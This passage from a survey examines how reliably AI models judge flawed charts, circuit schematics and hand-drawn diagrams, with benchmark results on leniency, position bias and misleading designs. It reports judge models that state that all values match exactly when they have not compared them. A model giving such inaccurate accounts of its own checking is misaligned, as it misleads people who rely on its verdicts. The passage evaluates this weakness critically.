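On reproductions, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 are almost equally accurate but tend to make opposite mistakes. Gemini-3-Pro passed 67 of the 159 flawed charts and rejected 10 of the 156 correct ones, while GPT-5.2 passed 26 and rejected 55. GPT-5.2 would be the safer choice for figures that go straight into a safety report. Gemini-3-Pro would be the better choice for a first pass, where a person checks the charts it accepts.

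Wu and colleagues describe a general bias towards accepting. The averages support this for edits, and the bias is extreme in some models. Kimi-VL accepted every correct edit and 97% of the flawed ones. But GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B were lenient on edits and strict on reproductions, so a model's leniency can depend on the task. One possible reason is that an edit comes with an instruction, and a judge that confirms the requested change may not check the rest of the chart. In one case, the instruction was to move the legend to the top left corner. Gemini-3-Pro accepted the result because the legend was in the right place, although it now covered one of the bars and its labels.

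The judges' explanations didn't reveal such mistakes. Seed1.6-VL accepted a reproduction in which one line had six data points instead of five, and wrote that all values and trends matched exactly. GPT-5.2 passed a chart with wrong data in one panel and described the values as a close match. A statement that "all values match" therefore isn't evidence that the model has compared them.

People did much better than the models. Ten computer science undergraduates agreed with the experts' labels on 95.6% of the reproductions and 89.3% of the edits. The group was small, but it beat the best models by 10 to 20 points. On the pairs, the students agreed with the experts far less often about some kinds of fault, at 64.8% for visual style and 66.7% for colour. The students could also answer "both good" or "both bad", which lowers agreement, but the figures still suggest that the choice of the "better"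 chart in those pairs is partly a matter of expert taste.

The harm from false accepts also depends on how many of the charts are flawed. Wu and colleagues inspected 200 first attempts at drawing charts by GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seed1.6-VL. Only 27 were correct, 14 produced no image, and the other 159 had an average of 2.2 kinds of fault each, most often missing or mismatched data. If Gemini-3-Pro judged those 186 images with the error rates it showed on reproductions, it would reject most of the flawed charts but still accept about 67 of them, along with about 25 correct ones. Nearly three quarters of the accepted charts would then be flawed. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the share would be about 60%. The true shares might be lower, since a chart with several faults gives the judge more chances to notice one.

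All these results come from models released by December 2025. The leading models of late 2026 read specialised charts far more accurately, so they should notice more wrong values. But better reading won't necessarily make them look beyond the requested edit, so their leniency may have improved less than their perception.

### Position bias, leniency and voting

When a model can't tell which of two charts is better, it often chooses by position. DeepSeek-VL chose the first chart 99.9% of the time, while ThinkLite-VL-7B and LLaVA-Critic-R1 strongly favoured the second. Stronger models also do this on pairs that are hard for them. Wu and colleagues attributed 35.0% of GPT-5.2's pairwise errors to position bias, and 32.8% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. An even split between the two positions doesn't prove that a model is reliable, since random guessing would also produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the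 first chart 49.9% of the time and still got almost half of the pairs wrong.

Further training can make a judge more lenient. LLaVA-Critic-R1 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further with reinforcement learning to critique other models' answers. The original model accepted 48.7% of the edits in ChartJudgeBench, and LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 72.2%. Specificity, the share of flawed charts a judge rejects, fell from 58.7% to 32.6% on edits and from 32.7% to 9.4% on reproductions.

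Wu and colleagues see the same trend in the MiMo-VL models, but the evidence there is mixed. The table shows MiMo-VL's specificity before and after reinforcement learning, with step-by-step reasoning off and on.

| MiMo-VL | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Editing, reasoning off | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| Editing, reasoning on | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Reproduction, reasoning off | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Reproduction, reasoning on | 66.7% | 71.7% |

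Only the first row shows a large shift towards leniency. With reasoning on, the model became slightly stricter. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce a lenient judge, but results from a few small models aren't enough to show that it usually does. A later section covers what happens to a generator trained against such a judge.

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped only some models. Wu and colleagues tried up to nine runs, with settings that made the answers more varied. GPT-5.2 improved moderately on edits and Gemini-3-Pro improved more clearly on reproductions, while most open models gained little or got slightly worse. Mixed results are expected, because voting makes a judge's occasional mistakes rarer but makes the mistakes it usually makes even more frequent. If a judge accepts a particular flawed chart in 30% of runs, a majority of nine accepts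 it only about 10% of the time. But if it accepts the chart in 70% of runs, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a larger effect, raising Gemini-3-Pro's specificity on edits from 64.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5.2's from 69.6% to 82.5%. Two of the three open models gained about four points, and the third, LLaVA-Critic-R1, gained nothing. Wu and colleagues report only specificity for this experiment, so some of the gain may have come from rejecting more charts overall, including correct ones.

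### Right numbers, misleading design

A chart can match its data exactly and still give a false impression. Suppose the bakery from the first section draws a bar chart of its sales of 40 and 60 cakes, with a vertical axis that starts at 30. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, although sales were only one and a half times as high. Inverted axes can also mislead, because larger values appear lower down and a rise looks like a fall. Three-dimensional effects enlarge whatever is nearest the viewer. Dual axes plot two series against different scales, so the point where the lines cross has no meaning.

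A model can fail on a misleading chart in two ways. It may be *misled* and draw the wrong conclusion about the data, or it may fail to *detect* that the design is misleading. A careful reader can take the right values from a chart with a truncated axis and never mention the axis. A model may also detect the flaw and still give the wrong answer.

*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about ordinary ones. On average, the models answered 26.4% of the questions about misleading charts correctly, compared with 25.6% for random guessing. They scored 23.8 percentage points higher on ordinary charts. Human accuracy also fell when the charts were misleading, from 80% to 39%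 on one of the question sets and from 89% to 49% on another.

Misleading designs affect people and models differently, however. When a chart showed quantities by area, people answered 91.5% of the questions correctly and the models only 7.4%. With dual axes, the models did better, at 35.5% against 16.1% for people. A person who quickly checks a model's verdicts may therefore catch some of its mistakes, but other designs, such as 3D effects, may mislead both.

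*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misleading ChartQA, a larger test that shows more directly what goes wrong. It has 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 kinds of misleading design and 10 types of chart. Experts wrote the first questions, GPT-4o generated variations, and twenty doctoral students in data visualization reviewed them. Every question includes a trap, the answer that a misled reader would choose. On a sample of 605 questions, the best of 16 models, the open InternVL2.5-78B, answered 48.0% correctly. GPT-4o answered 34.9% correctly and chose the trap 38.4% of the time. The next table shows averages across the models for some of the designs. Guessing would give about 25% in each column.

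| Design | Right answer | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Axis that runs in an unusual direction | 24.5% | 66.9% |
| Cherry-picked data | 31.7% | 52.2% |
| Dual axes | 33.1% | 35.7% |
| Badly chosen axis range | 29.0% | 33.3% |
| Shapes out of proportion to the data | 40.7% | 18.6% |
| Data grouped in an unsuitable way | 49.4% | 13.9% |

In the first row, unlike the others, nearly all the models' errors were of one kind. The models had apparently read the chart well enough but assumed that a higher position meant a larger value. The food web with a backwards arrow, in the previous section, could lead to the same kind of mistake.

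Warning a model about a chart's flaw helps little. Tonglet and colleagues tested six ways to protect three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from misleading charts. A warning that described the exact design flaw raised accuracy by at most 4.9 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points when the model first extracted a data table from the chart and a text-only model then answered from the table alone, because a table has no axis to truncate or invert. Most of this gain disappeared when the researchers supplied the misleading chart along with the table, because the models kept relying on the picture.

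With the table method, extraction errors lowered accuracy on ordinary charts by up to 8.5 points, and inverted axes, 3D effects and dual axes can themselves cause such errors. Redrawing the chart from the extracted table with standard settings gave smaller gains, which were significant for two of the three models, and caused no significant loss on ordinary charts. Both methods help a model answer correctly, but neither detects flaws, so a judge that uses them would still have to compare the original chart with the redrawn one to find out what was wrong.

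### Detecting a misleading design

The simplest way to detect flaws is to ask about one visible feature at a time. In *Evaluating Compliance with Visualization Guidelines in Diagrams for Scientific Publications*, Rückert, Bloch and Friedrich (2025) asked open models, mainly the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 13 questions about each of 1,010 diagrams from biomedical papers. The table gives that model's best result for each fault across five prompting methods. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

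| Fault | Diagrams that have it | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D effect | 35 | 97% | 0% |
| No legend | 531 | 95% | 1% |
| Missing axis label | 283 | 70% | 5% |
| Missing tick marks or tick labels | 218 | 61% | 31% |
| Compression artifacts | 270 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The first two results are less impressive than they look, because 30 of the 35 diagrams with a 3D effect were surface plots, which are three-dimensional by nature, and many diagrams without a legend don't need one. The model could tell whether a legend was present, but it wasn't tested on whether one was needed. Its worst result was on compression artifacts, which it noticed in one diagram out of 270. Rückert and colleagues suspect that the artifacts are lost when the image is converted to tokens. GPT-4o found 54% of them, so the limit doesn't apply to all models.

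The prompt affected how often the model noticed missing axis labels. The model caught 16% of the diagrams with a missing label when asked for a plain yes or no, and 70% when it could answer freely first and then condense its answer to yes or no.

Misleading designs are harder to judge because the model has to work out how a feature affects the reader's impression. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misviz, a benchmark of 2,604 real charts. About 69% contain at least one of 12 kinds of misleading design, such as truncated or inverted axes, 3D effects, dual axes, and bars whose heights don't match their labels. The prompt defined all 12, and the model had to list those that applied. The false-alarm column is calculated from the published accuracy.

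| Model | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts flagged | Exact faults named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 54% |
| o3 | 90% | 31% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87% | 59% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96% | 75% | 5% |

These judges were too harsh, whereas most of those in ChartJudgeBench were too lenient. The task probably explains some of this, because a model given a list of 12 faults is more likely to report one. The models also often flagged a misleading chart without correctly identifying its faults. GPT-4.1 flagged 94% of the misleading charts but named the right set of faults in only 54% of them. Qwen2.5-VL-32B flagged nearly every chart and almost never identified the fault, so its warnings would rarely help someone repair a chart.

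Even the figures for flagging misleading charts may overstate the models' ability. The sound charts came from an online forum for beautiful charts, and many of the misleading ones came from a forum and a website devoted to ugly ones, so a model could do fairly well by recognising careful design. A second dataset, Misviz-synth, removes most of that clue by using the same plotting library and the same collection of real data tables for both sound and misleading charts. On Misviz-synth, GPT-4.1 and o3 reached 67% and 68% accuracy, while calling every chart misleading would score 61%. Tonglet and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation for the drop, that the synthetic charts often have many tick marks that the models fail to check.

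They also examined 60 of GPT-4.1's errors, 30 from each dataset. In 27 cases, the model had misapplied a definition. For example, it reported dual axes on a chart with only one vertical axis because the chart had several lines. On the real charts, 10 of the 30 errors came from misjudging the size of bars or slices. On the synthetic charts, 14 came from misreading the axes, typically by overlooking uneven intervals on a long axis.

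Ordinary software raises far fewer false alarms if it has accurate axis data. Tonglet and colleagues wrote a program with fixed rules, such as checking whether the tick values rise in equal steps. When the program had the true axis data, 99.7% of its warnings were correct, but it found only 52% of the misleading charts because it had rules for just six of the 12 misleading designs. When another model extracted the axis data from real images, the program found 20% of the misleading charts, and 37% of its warnings were false.

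Newer models read charts better but have not clearly solved the problem of detecting flawed ones. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 53 reading questions about ordinary charts to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which answered 79.9%, 91.1% and 93.7% correctly. Each model beat the general public on most of the questions. The researchers then asked the models to list any misleading elements in charts from Misleading ChartQA and, as a control, in corrected versions of some of those charts. All three did poorly. Claude Opus 4.5, the weakest reader, was the best at detection, so a reading score doesn't show which model will judge charts best.

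Seto and colleagues left out two kinds of fault, concealed uncertainty and missing data, because charts with these faults don't look misleading unless one knows what question the reader is trying to answer. Many misleading charts outside benchmarks are like this. For *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) gathered 2,336 posts with charts about COVID-19, half of them misleading. The faults included bad design and bad reasoning, such as picking only the countries that support a claim. The researchers asked 16 models whether each chart was misleading, without listing faults to look for, and scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

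GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 0.23 under one prompt and 0.21 under another, and the weakest model scored 0.04. On this balanced set, 0.23 means being right about 62% of the time if the errors are split evenly between correct and flawed charts. GPT-4.1, an older model, gets about 0.6 on the same measure when it is calculated from its Misviz results. The labels partly explain the gap, since Blasilli and Angelini themselves call the judgment complex and often subjective. But Misviz is also easier because it defines everything the model has to look for and excludes faults of reasoning, such as charting infections in only three hand-picked countries. The axes of such a chart may be flawless, and the model can't tell from the image how the other countries fared.

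## Can models check circuit schematics?

A *schematic* is a diagram of the components in an electronic circuit and the connections between them. Models usually name the components correctly but often misread the connections, which determine what the circuit does. In a study of drawings from a power utility, six models from 2024 and 2025 passed an average of 12% of the checks when they worked from the image. The average rose to 47% when software took the connections from the design file and applied fixed rules to them.

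### What makes a schematic correct

A correct schematic has the right types of component, each the right way round, with the right terminals joined. A terminal, or pin, is a point where a component connects to the rest of the circuit. Orientation matters for parts with a *polarity*, such as batteries and diodes, which behave differently when reversed. Connections are especially hard to judge by eye because a tiny change in the picture can greatly change the circuit.

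In an example circuit, a 9-volt battery feeds two pairs of resistors. In one pair, R1 (100 ohms) connects the positive side to point A, and R2 (200 ohms) connects A to ground, the zero-volt reference. In the other, R3 (200 ohms) connects the positive side to B, and R4 (100 ohms) connects B to ground. Each pair divides the voltage in proportion to its resistances, so A is at 9 × 200/300 = 6 volts and B is at 9 × 100/300 = 3 volts. Two wires carry these voltages to an output socket and cross on the way.

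By a common convention, crossing wires are connected only if there is a dot where they cross. Adding just that dot, a few pixels wide, connects A and B, so both settle at 4.5 volts and the 3-volt difference between the outputs disappears.

The change is much easier to see in a *netlist*. A *net* is a group of terminals that share one electrical connection, and a netlist records all the nets in a circuit. One way to write it is to list the nets that each component touches:

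| Component | Nets without the dot | Nets with the dot |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, 9 volts | supply, ground | supply, ground |
| R1, 100 ohms | supply, A | supply, A |
| R2, 200 ohms | A, ground | A, ground |
| R3, 200 ohms | supply, B | supply, A |
| R4, 100 ohms | B, ground | A, ground |

A program can find the two changed lines by comparing text. A netlist also leaves out layout, so two drawings that look different can have the same netlist.

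A valid netlist can still describe a bad design. Design software runs *electrical rule checks*, which catch faults such as pins that connect to nothing. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues point out in *DRCY* (2026) that such a check can confirm that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not that it leads to the reset circuit the manufacturer specifies. A judge needs a reference to decide that, usually the component's datasheet.

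### How well models recover the connections

*AMSbench* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models from 2024 and early 2025 on schematics of analog and mixed-signal circuits, such as amplifiers and analog-to-digital converters. The questions ranged from naming a component to writing out the whole netlist. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Names the component type | Says whether two components connect | Lists a component's connections exactly | Netlist edit distance (lower is better) |
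|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 60% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 73% | 16% | 1.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 76% | 27% | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86% | 77% | 14% | 2.38 |

Whether two components connect is a true-or-false question, so guessing would give about 50%. The edit distance in the last column measures how far the model's netlist is from the true one:

edit distance = (connections missed + connections invented) / connections in the true netlist

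An empty netlist would score 1, because it misses every connection and invents none. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower, which is better, and even its score rose to 1.34 on circuits with more than 16 components. Shi and colleagues attribute many of the errors to models attaching pins to the wrong component.

*Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (Kochar, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2026) describes a similar failure. GPT-4o was given the schematic of a comparator, a circuit that reports which of two voltages is higher. It counted the 11 transistors correctly but got their types wrong, listing three PMOS and eight NMOS when the drawing had seven PMOS and four NMOS. It also connected the input signals to the drains of two transistors instead of their gates, which is a serious error because the gate is the terminal that controls a transistor.

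The same Gemini model did much better on another benchmark, *CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on both component detection and connection identification, with 200 questions in each set. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88% on connections and GPT-4o scored 70%. The circuits may have been easier. Some came from a program that places no more than about 15 components on a regular grid.

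Even when it has the right connections, a model may not be able to work out what a circuit does. When Akbari and colleagues asked for equations describing newly generated circuits, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 19% right. In 100 of its attempts to derive how a circuit's output depends on its input, which they also analyzed, the model identified all the components 97% of the time but correctly derived the impedance at the output only 8% of the time. A judge with this weakness could confirm that a schematic matches a reference but would struggle to tell whether a new design works.

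Models can also misread the polarity of voltage and current sources. In *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 83 undergraduate circuit problems. It solved 66, and misread source polarity was one of its main errors. They had another program crop each source out of the diagram so that Gemini could reread its polarity without the surrounding circuit. They also compared Gemini's answers with a circuit simulation and made it retry when the two disagreed, and a person examined the remaining cases. The full system solved 81 of the 83 problems.

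Cropping suits polarity checks because the plus and minus signs are next to the symbol. It is less suited to checking connections, since a wire may cross the whole page and a crop can cut it in two. In *Circuit-MLLM*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o crop the relevant regions before it decided whether components were connected. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 68% on easy circuits and from 47% to 44% on hard ones.

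Deng and colleagues also built a larger test, Circuit-MLLM-Bench, with 5,000 questions about 1,000 schematics. GPT-5.1 named the component type correctly in 96.5% of cases, but scored only 61.1% on whether components connect and listed all of a component's connections correctly in 30.2% of cases. The team's own model, a version of the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on circuits, scored 97.4%, 72.6% and 57.3% on the same three tasks.

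Specialised training clearly helped, but the comparison favours the trained model, which was trained on the same five types of question used in the test. The comparison also leaves out Gemini. On AMSbench, the specialised model scored 75% for listing connections, with partial credit, compared with 65% for GPT-5.1. More than a year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 88%.

*Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on listing every element and connection in computer-drawn diagrams from six domains, including circuits, food webs and workflows. GPT-5.6 had an F1 score of 96.8% on the elements and 81.1% on the connections, averaged over the domains. The diagrams have about 23 connections each, so 81% corresponds to roughly four missed and four invented per diagram. This is a large improvement on the netlists of early 2025, though the diagrams aren't directly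 comparable. This error rate would still be too high for a judge that has to find one wrong wire.

Models have improved more slowly at recognising components on at least one benchmark. *SPARC* (2026) reports F1 scores for component identification of 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 54.4% for Sonnet 4.6. Models reach 90% or more when they only have to name a component's type, which suggests that finding every component in a drawing is much harder.

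### Judging by the labels

A model may also guess a circuit's function from its labels and ignore the wiring. In *From Mirage to Grounding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to translate circuit diagrams into Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. With each diagram, the models received a header naming the circuit's inputs and outputs. The researchers simulated the resulting code to check whether it behaved correctly. They then replaced the diagram with a blank image and kept the header.

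The models did as well or better without the diagram. One circuit had outputs named "sum" and "cout" (carry out), which are enough to identify it as an adder. In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced all such names in the header and the diagram with neutral ones. The table shows how often the code worked.

| Model | Real names, with diagram | Real names, blank image | Neutral names, with diagram | Neutral names, blank image |
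|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 47.9% | 24.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 39.5% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 63.5% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

GPT-5.4 could get some information from the diagram, since with neutral names it did much better with the diagram than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with real names, so a test that used only real names would have ranked it as the best reader of circuits. But it did worse with the diagram than without it, by almost 11 points with real names and by under 4 points with neutral ones.

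The task was to write code, not to judge a drawing, and some of the failures may have been coding errors. But a model that took the same shortcut when judging a schematic would approve an adder with a wrong connection because of the labels "sum" and "cout". As with the backwards arrow in a food web, it would rely on its background knowledge of the correct circuit instead of checking the one drawn.

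### Auditing a power utility's drawings

Ma, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, tested models directly on finding faults in schematics. They took 60 cases from a regional power utility's engineering drawings, covering ten kinds of violation:

- **Labelling:** terminal numbers that are misaligned, duplicated or missing.
- **Grounding:** a ground connection in the wrong place, more than one ground, or none.
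- **Wiring:** a break in a circuit, reversed polarity, a short between two circuits, or a missing phase (one of the conductors of an alternating-current supply).

Each model received the image and the rule it had to check. The researchers made 10 to 20 altered copies of every case by rotating, shifting or rescaling the drawing or adding noise, which gave about 900 images. When combining the results for each original case, they counted rotated versions as correct if the model was right in either orientation and took a majority vote over the other changes.

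In the second condition, the same models worked with a graph of the circuit and a library of fixed checks. The table shows the share of the ten violation types that each model handled correctly.

| Model | From the image | With the graph and fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 60% |
| GLM-4.5V | 0% | 30% |
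| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 12% | 47% |

The system builds the graph from the original computer-aided design (CAD) file, not from the image. This file stores the drawing as lines, arcs, text and standard symbols with exact coordinates. A language model groups these into components, which become the nodes of the graph. The system adds an edge between two components if their line ends lie within a set distance of each other, unless the wires merely cross. It also attaches details such as polarity and terminal numbers to the nodes. The improvement from 12% to 47% therefore shows the value of having the source file, and doesn't apply to someone who has only a scan or a screenshot.

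One of the grounding rules shows how a check works. A *current transformer* converts a large current into a small one that instruments can measure, and its output circuit must be grounded at exactly one point. The model first translates the written rule into a command that specifies the part of the graph to examine and the check to run. The check then counts the ground nodes in that part:

g = number of nodes of type "ground"

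A circuit complies only if it has exactly one ground (g = 1). In one of the cases, the program found g = 2 and reported a violation. The models working from the image had recognised the transformer and the ground symbols but failed to work out that two of the grounds belonged to the same circuit.

Only four of the six models passed the check for multiple grounds, and only two passed the check for a missing ground. Counting is trivial once the graph is right and the model has chosen the right part of it, so the errors must arise earlier, when the system builds the graph or when the model selects the region and the check. The model's choices probably matter a lot, since scores with the graph ranged from 10% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

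Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Average | Where it lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47% | |
| Model examines the whole graph, not a selected part | about 39% | Wiring |
| Graph without polarity, labels and other details | about 34% | Polarity and missing phases |
| Model reads the graph itself, without the fixed checks | about 28% | Grounding |
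| Image only | 12% | |

Giving the models the graph as text raised the average by about 16 points, and running fixed checks on the graph added another 19. Even with every connection written out, the models made many mistakes in applying the rules, so misreading the images explains only part of their failures.

Each model's percentage is based on only ten checks, one per violation type, so changing one result moves the score by ten points. From images, GPT-5 passed five checks, and the other five models together passed two out of 50. GPT-5 gained little from the graph. It passed three checks that it had failed from the image but failed two that it had passed, those for misaligned terminal numbers and shorts between circuits.

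No model detected the break in a circuit in either condition. This is surprising because a break should be easy to find in a graph, where it splits the circuit into two separate pieces. One possible cause is the rule that joins nearby line ends, which could close the break if the gap is small.

Ma and colleagues describe the image-only results as near chance, but 12% is much too low for that. Each case is either compliant or in violation, so random guessing would be right half the time. If each case were shown in two rotations and counted as correct when either answer was right, guessing would score 75%. Either the models must have been systematically wrong, or the scoring must have required more than a yes or no, such as the location of the fault.

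Leniency could explain systematic errors, because a judge that approved every drawing would score close to zero if most of the cases contained violations. The study doesn't report false alarms separately, so it can't show whether the models were lenient or whether the fixed checks also rejected sound drawings.

### When models grade generated schematics

Engineers made the utility's drawings, but Kulkarni and Pudukotai Dinkarrao (2026), in *MultModLM*, tested whether models could judge schematics drawn by other models. The researchers gave versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the code for 99 hardware modules and asked them to draw each one's schematic as an image. Most of the modules test numbers for some property, such as whether the digits form a palindrome. The same code can have several valid schematics, so the researchers supplied no reference drawing.

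Each model then judged the other's schematics against the code, answering true or false on eight criteria, including data flow, control signals, clock timing, labels, legibility and overall correctness. GPT accepted Gemini's work on 31.4% of the criteria, and Gemini accepted GPT's on 29.7%. People rated the schematics on the same criteria. Agreement with the human ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.013 for GPT and 0.000 for Gemini.

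The paper concludes that model judges are unreliable for hardware schematics. That may be true, but kappa is also zero when one side gives the same answer every time, as with the judge in the first section that accepted every chart. Suppose people reject all of 100 items, while the model accepts 30 and rejects 70. They agree on 70 items, exactly the number expected by chance. Kappa stays at zero however many items the model accepts, unless it accepts none, which makes kappa undefined.

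The published example fits this pattern. The human rater and GPT both rejected the schematic on all eight criteria, while Gemini accepted it on three: structure, timing and reset behaviour. If people rejected nearly everything in the full set as well, we can learn very little from the kappa values about whether the models can separate good schematics from bad ones, because the set would contain hardly any good ones.

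If nearly all the schematics were wrong on nearly every criterion, the result would still reflect badly on the models, because roughly 30% of their ratings would be false accepts. But Kulkarni and Pudukotai Dinkarrao don't report how often people accepted each criterion, how many people took part or how well they agreed with each other. Without the human acceptance rates, readers can't tell whether the result comes from poor judgment or a badly unbalanced test.

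### Systems that check real designs

Some systems built for checking report better results. They differ in whether they read the image or the design file.

*Intelligent Power Grid Design Review via Active Perception-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works from pixels. Power-grid drawings can exceed 12,000 by 9,000 pixels, and shrinking one to about 1,000 pixels across would reduce a label 30 pixels high to less than three. The model therefore uses the small version only to propose regions relevant to the rule, such as the panel that contains a transformer's output circuit. It then examines each region at full resolution and records the symbols, connections and text, with a confidence score for each. Finally, it combines these findings, applies the rule and reports any violation with its location.

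The researchers, some of whom also worked on the graph system, tested this approach on the rule that a current transformer's output circuit must have a single ground. About 75% of the system's warnings were correct, and it found about 80% of the violations. It used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model from the same family as the one that failed all ten checks when working from the image in the other study. This suggests that looking at the right region in enough detail can help considerably.

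The evidence is thin, however. The test used only one rule and 12 drawings from the laboratory's own archives. The paper claims an improvement over asking the model directly but gives no score for that method on the same drawings. The model also missed about a third of the regions it should have examined, which limits what the later stages can find.

A system can also convert the image into a netlist and check that. *AutoVSR* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to derive equations from schematics. A program checks the model's netlist for faults such as a missing ground, a component with a loose end or a short across a voltage source. It returns any errors to the model, which can generate the netlist up to three times. The method raised accuracy by 30 to 59 percentage points over models that answered directly from the image.

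The same loop could be harmful when a model is judging a schematic, because it assumes that the drawing is correct and that any fault in the netlist is a reading error. If the drawing lacked a ground, the feedback might prompt the model to add one to the netlist, which would hide the fault. The program also can't detect a misreading that produces a valid circuit. In the earlier example, the netlists with and without the dot would both pass.

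According to Dumont and colleagues, DRCY, a commercial system from the hardware-software company AllSpice, reads the circuit itself from the native files of design programs such as Altium, OrCAD and KiCad, rather than from an image. These files supply the components, pins and nets. One language-model agent divides the components into functional groups, such as a voltage regulator and the parts around it. Other agents find the datasheet for each component and extract its pin functions, limits and recommended circuits. Reviewing agents then compare every pin in each group with the datasheets.

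Several copies of the reviewing agent examine each group independently, and another agent reconciles their findings. This second agent gives more weight to faults that several copies report. If only one copy reports a fault, it checks the fault against the schematic and datasheet before deciding whether to keep it. A majority vote would discard such a fault even if it were real. DRCY then posts the results as comments on the design, with a link to the datasheet it used, so an engineer can check the reasoning.

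DRCY takes less than 20 minutes to check a typical ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components. Dumont and colleagues, who work for AllSpice, report that several large companies use it, including makers of autonomous vehicles and spacecraft. They don't report how many faults it finds or how many of its warnings are false. The companies' use of DRCY suggests that engineers find some of its comments worth reading. But they may not know what it misses, because a fault that both DRCY and the human reviewer miss may not show up until somebody builds the board.

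## Can models grade geometric figures, physics sketches and flowcharts?

The best of 16 models from 2025 graded 78.4% of a set of hand-drawn diagrams correctly, compared with 83.3% for three non-experts. Without a reference drawing, the best model's score fell to 70%. The evidence on the leading models of late 2026 is mostly a handful of examples, some of them good. Studies of software diagrams mostly give the model text instead of an image.

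### Why resemblance is a poor guide

One problem in the SketchJudge benchmark is to draw a flowchart of a cash machine. The customer selects an amount, the machine checks the balance, and if there isn't enough money, the "No" arrow should go back to "Select amount". In one answer, the arrow goes back to "Check balance" instead, so the machine would compare the same amount with the same balance forever. The drawing otherwise looks much like the reference. GPT-5 identified the wrong arrow and also a wrong symbol, since "Enter PIN" was in a rectangle instead of a parallelogram, the symbol for input.

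Geometric constructions are harder to grade because the result can look right when the method is wrong. Another problem gives a right-angled triangle ABC and asks for the line that bisects the right angle at C, extended until it meets the longest side AB at D. One person instead joined C to the midpoint of AB, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the drawing. A bisector divides the opposite side in the ratio of the two adjacent sides, so if AC is 9 cm and BC is 10 cm, D should be 9/19 of the way from A to B. That is only 3.5 mm from the midpoint, about the error a shaky hand might produce. The compass marks show which method was used, because arcs centred on A and B belong to a midpoint construction.

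Models can also reject correct work. In a third problem, where the task was to copy an angle, one person transferred a length with two short arcs instead of the usual single arc. The method is valid, but Su and colleagues report that GLM-4.6V, an open model, rejected it.

Automatic scores that compare structure have a similar weakness. *A Formalism-Aware Reward Loop for Handwritten UML-to-PlantUML Generation* (2026) describes a model that converts sketches in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, into code. In one case, the model wrote a decision as a "switch" where the reference had an "if", and the score counted this as an error even though the two diagrams had the same structure and logic.

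### How the models scored

SketchJudge contains 1,015 drawings by 18 people, made in answer to 100 problems in geometry, 50 in physics, 100 on charts and 50 on flowcharts. 470 of the drawings are correct and 545 are flawed. Three annotators described what was wrong with each flawed drawing, and GPT-4o helped sort the descriptions into 23 types of error, which teachers and other experts refined. The types include reversed polarity, a missing step and an unsuitable kind of chart. In the main test, the model receives the problem, a reference drawing and one answer, and names the errors in any answer it rejects. The last column of the table gives the overlap between the named and actual errors, from 0 to 100.

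| Grader | Geometry | Physics | Charts | Flowcharts | All | Naming errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three non-experts | 83.3% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.8% | 73.4% | 82.6% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0% | 71.7% | 80.1% | 81.6% | 77.7% | 58.3 |
| o3 | 72.4% | 73.8% | 78.0% | 73.5% | 74.6% | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.0% | 67.8% | 75.6% | 79.5% | 73.0% | 57.1 |
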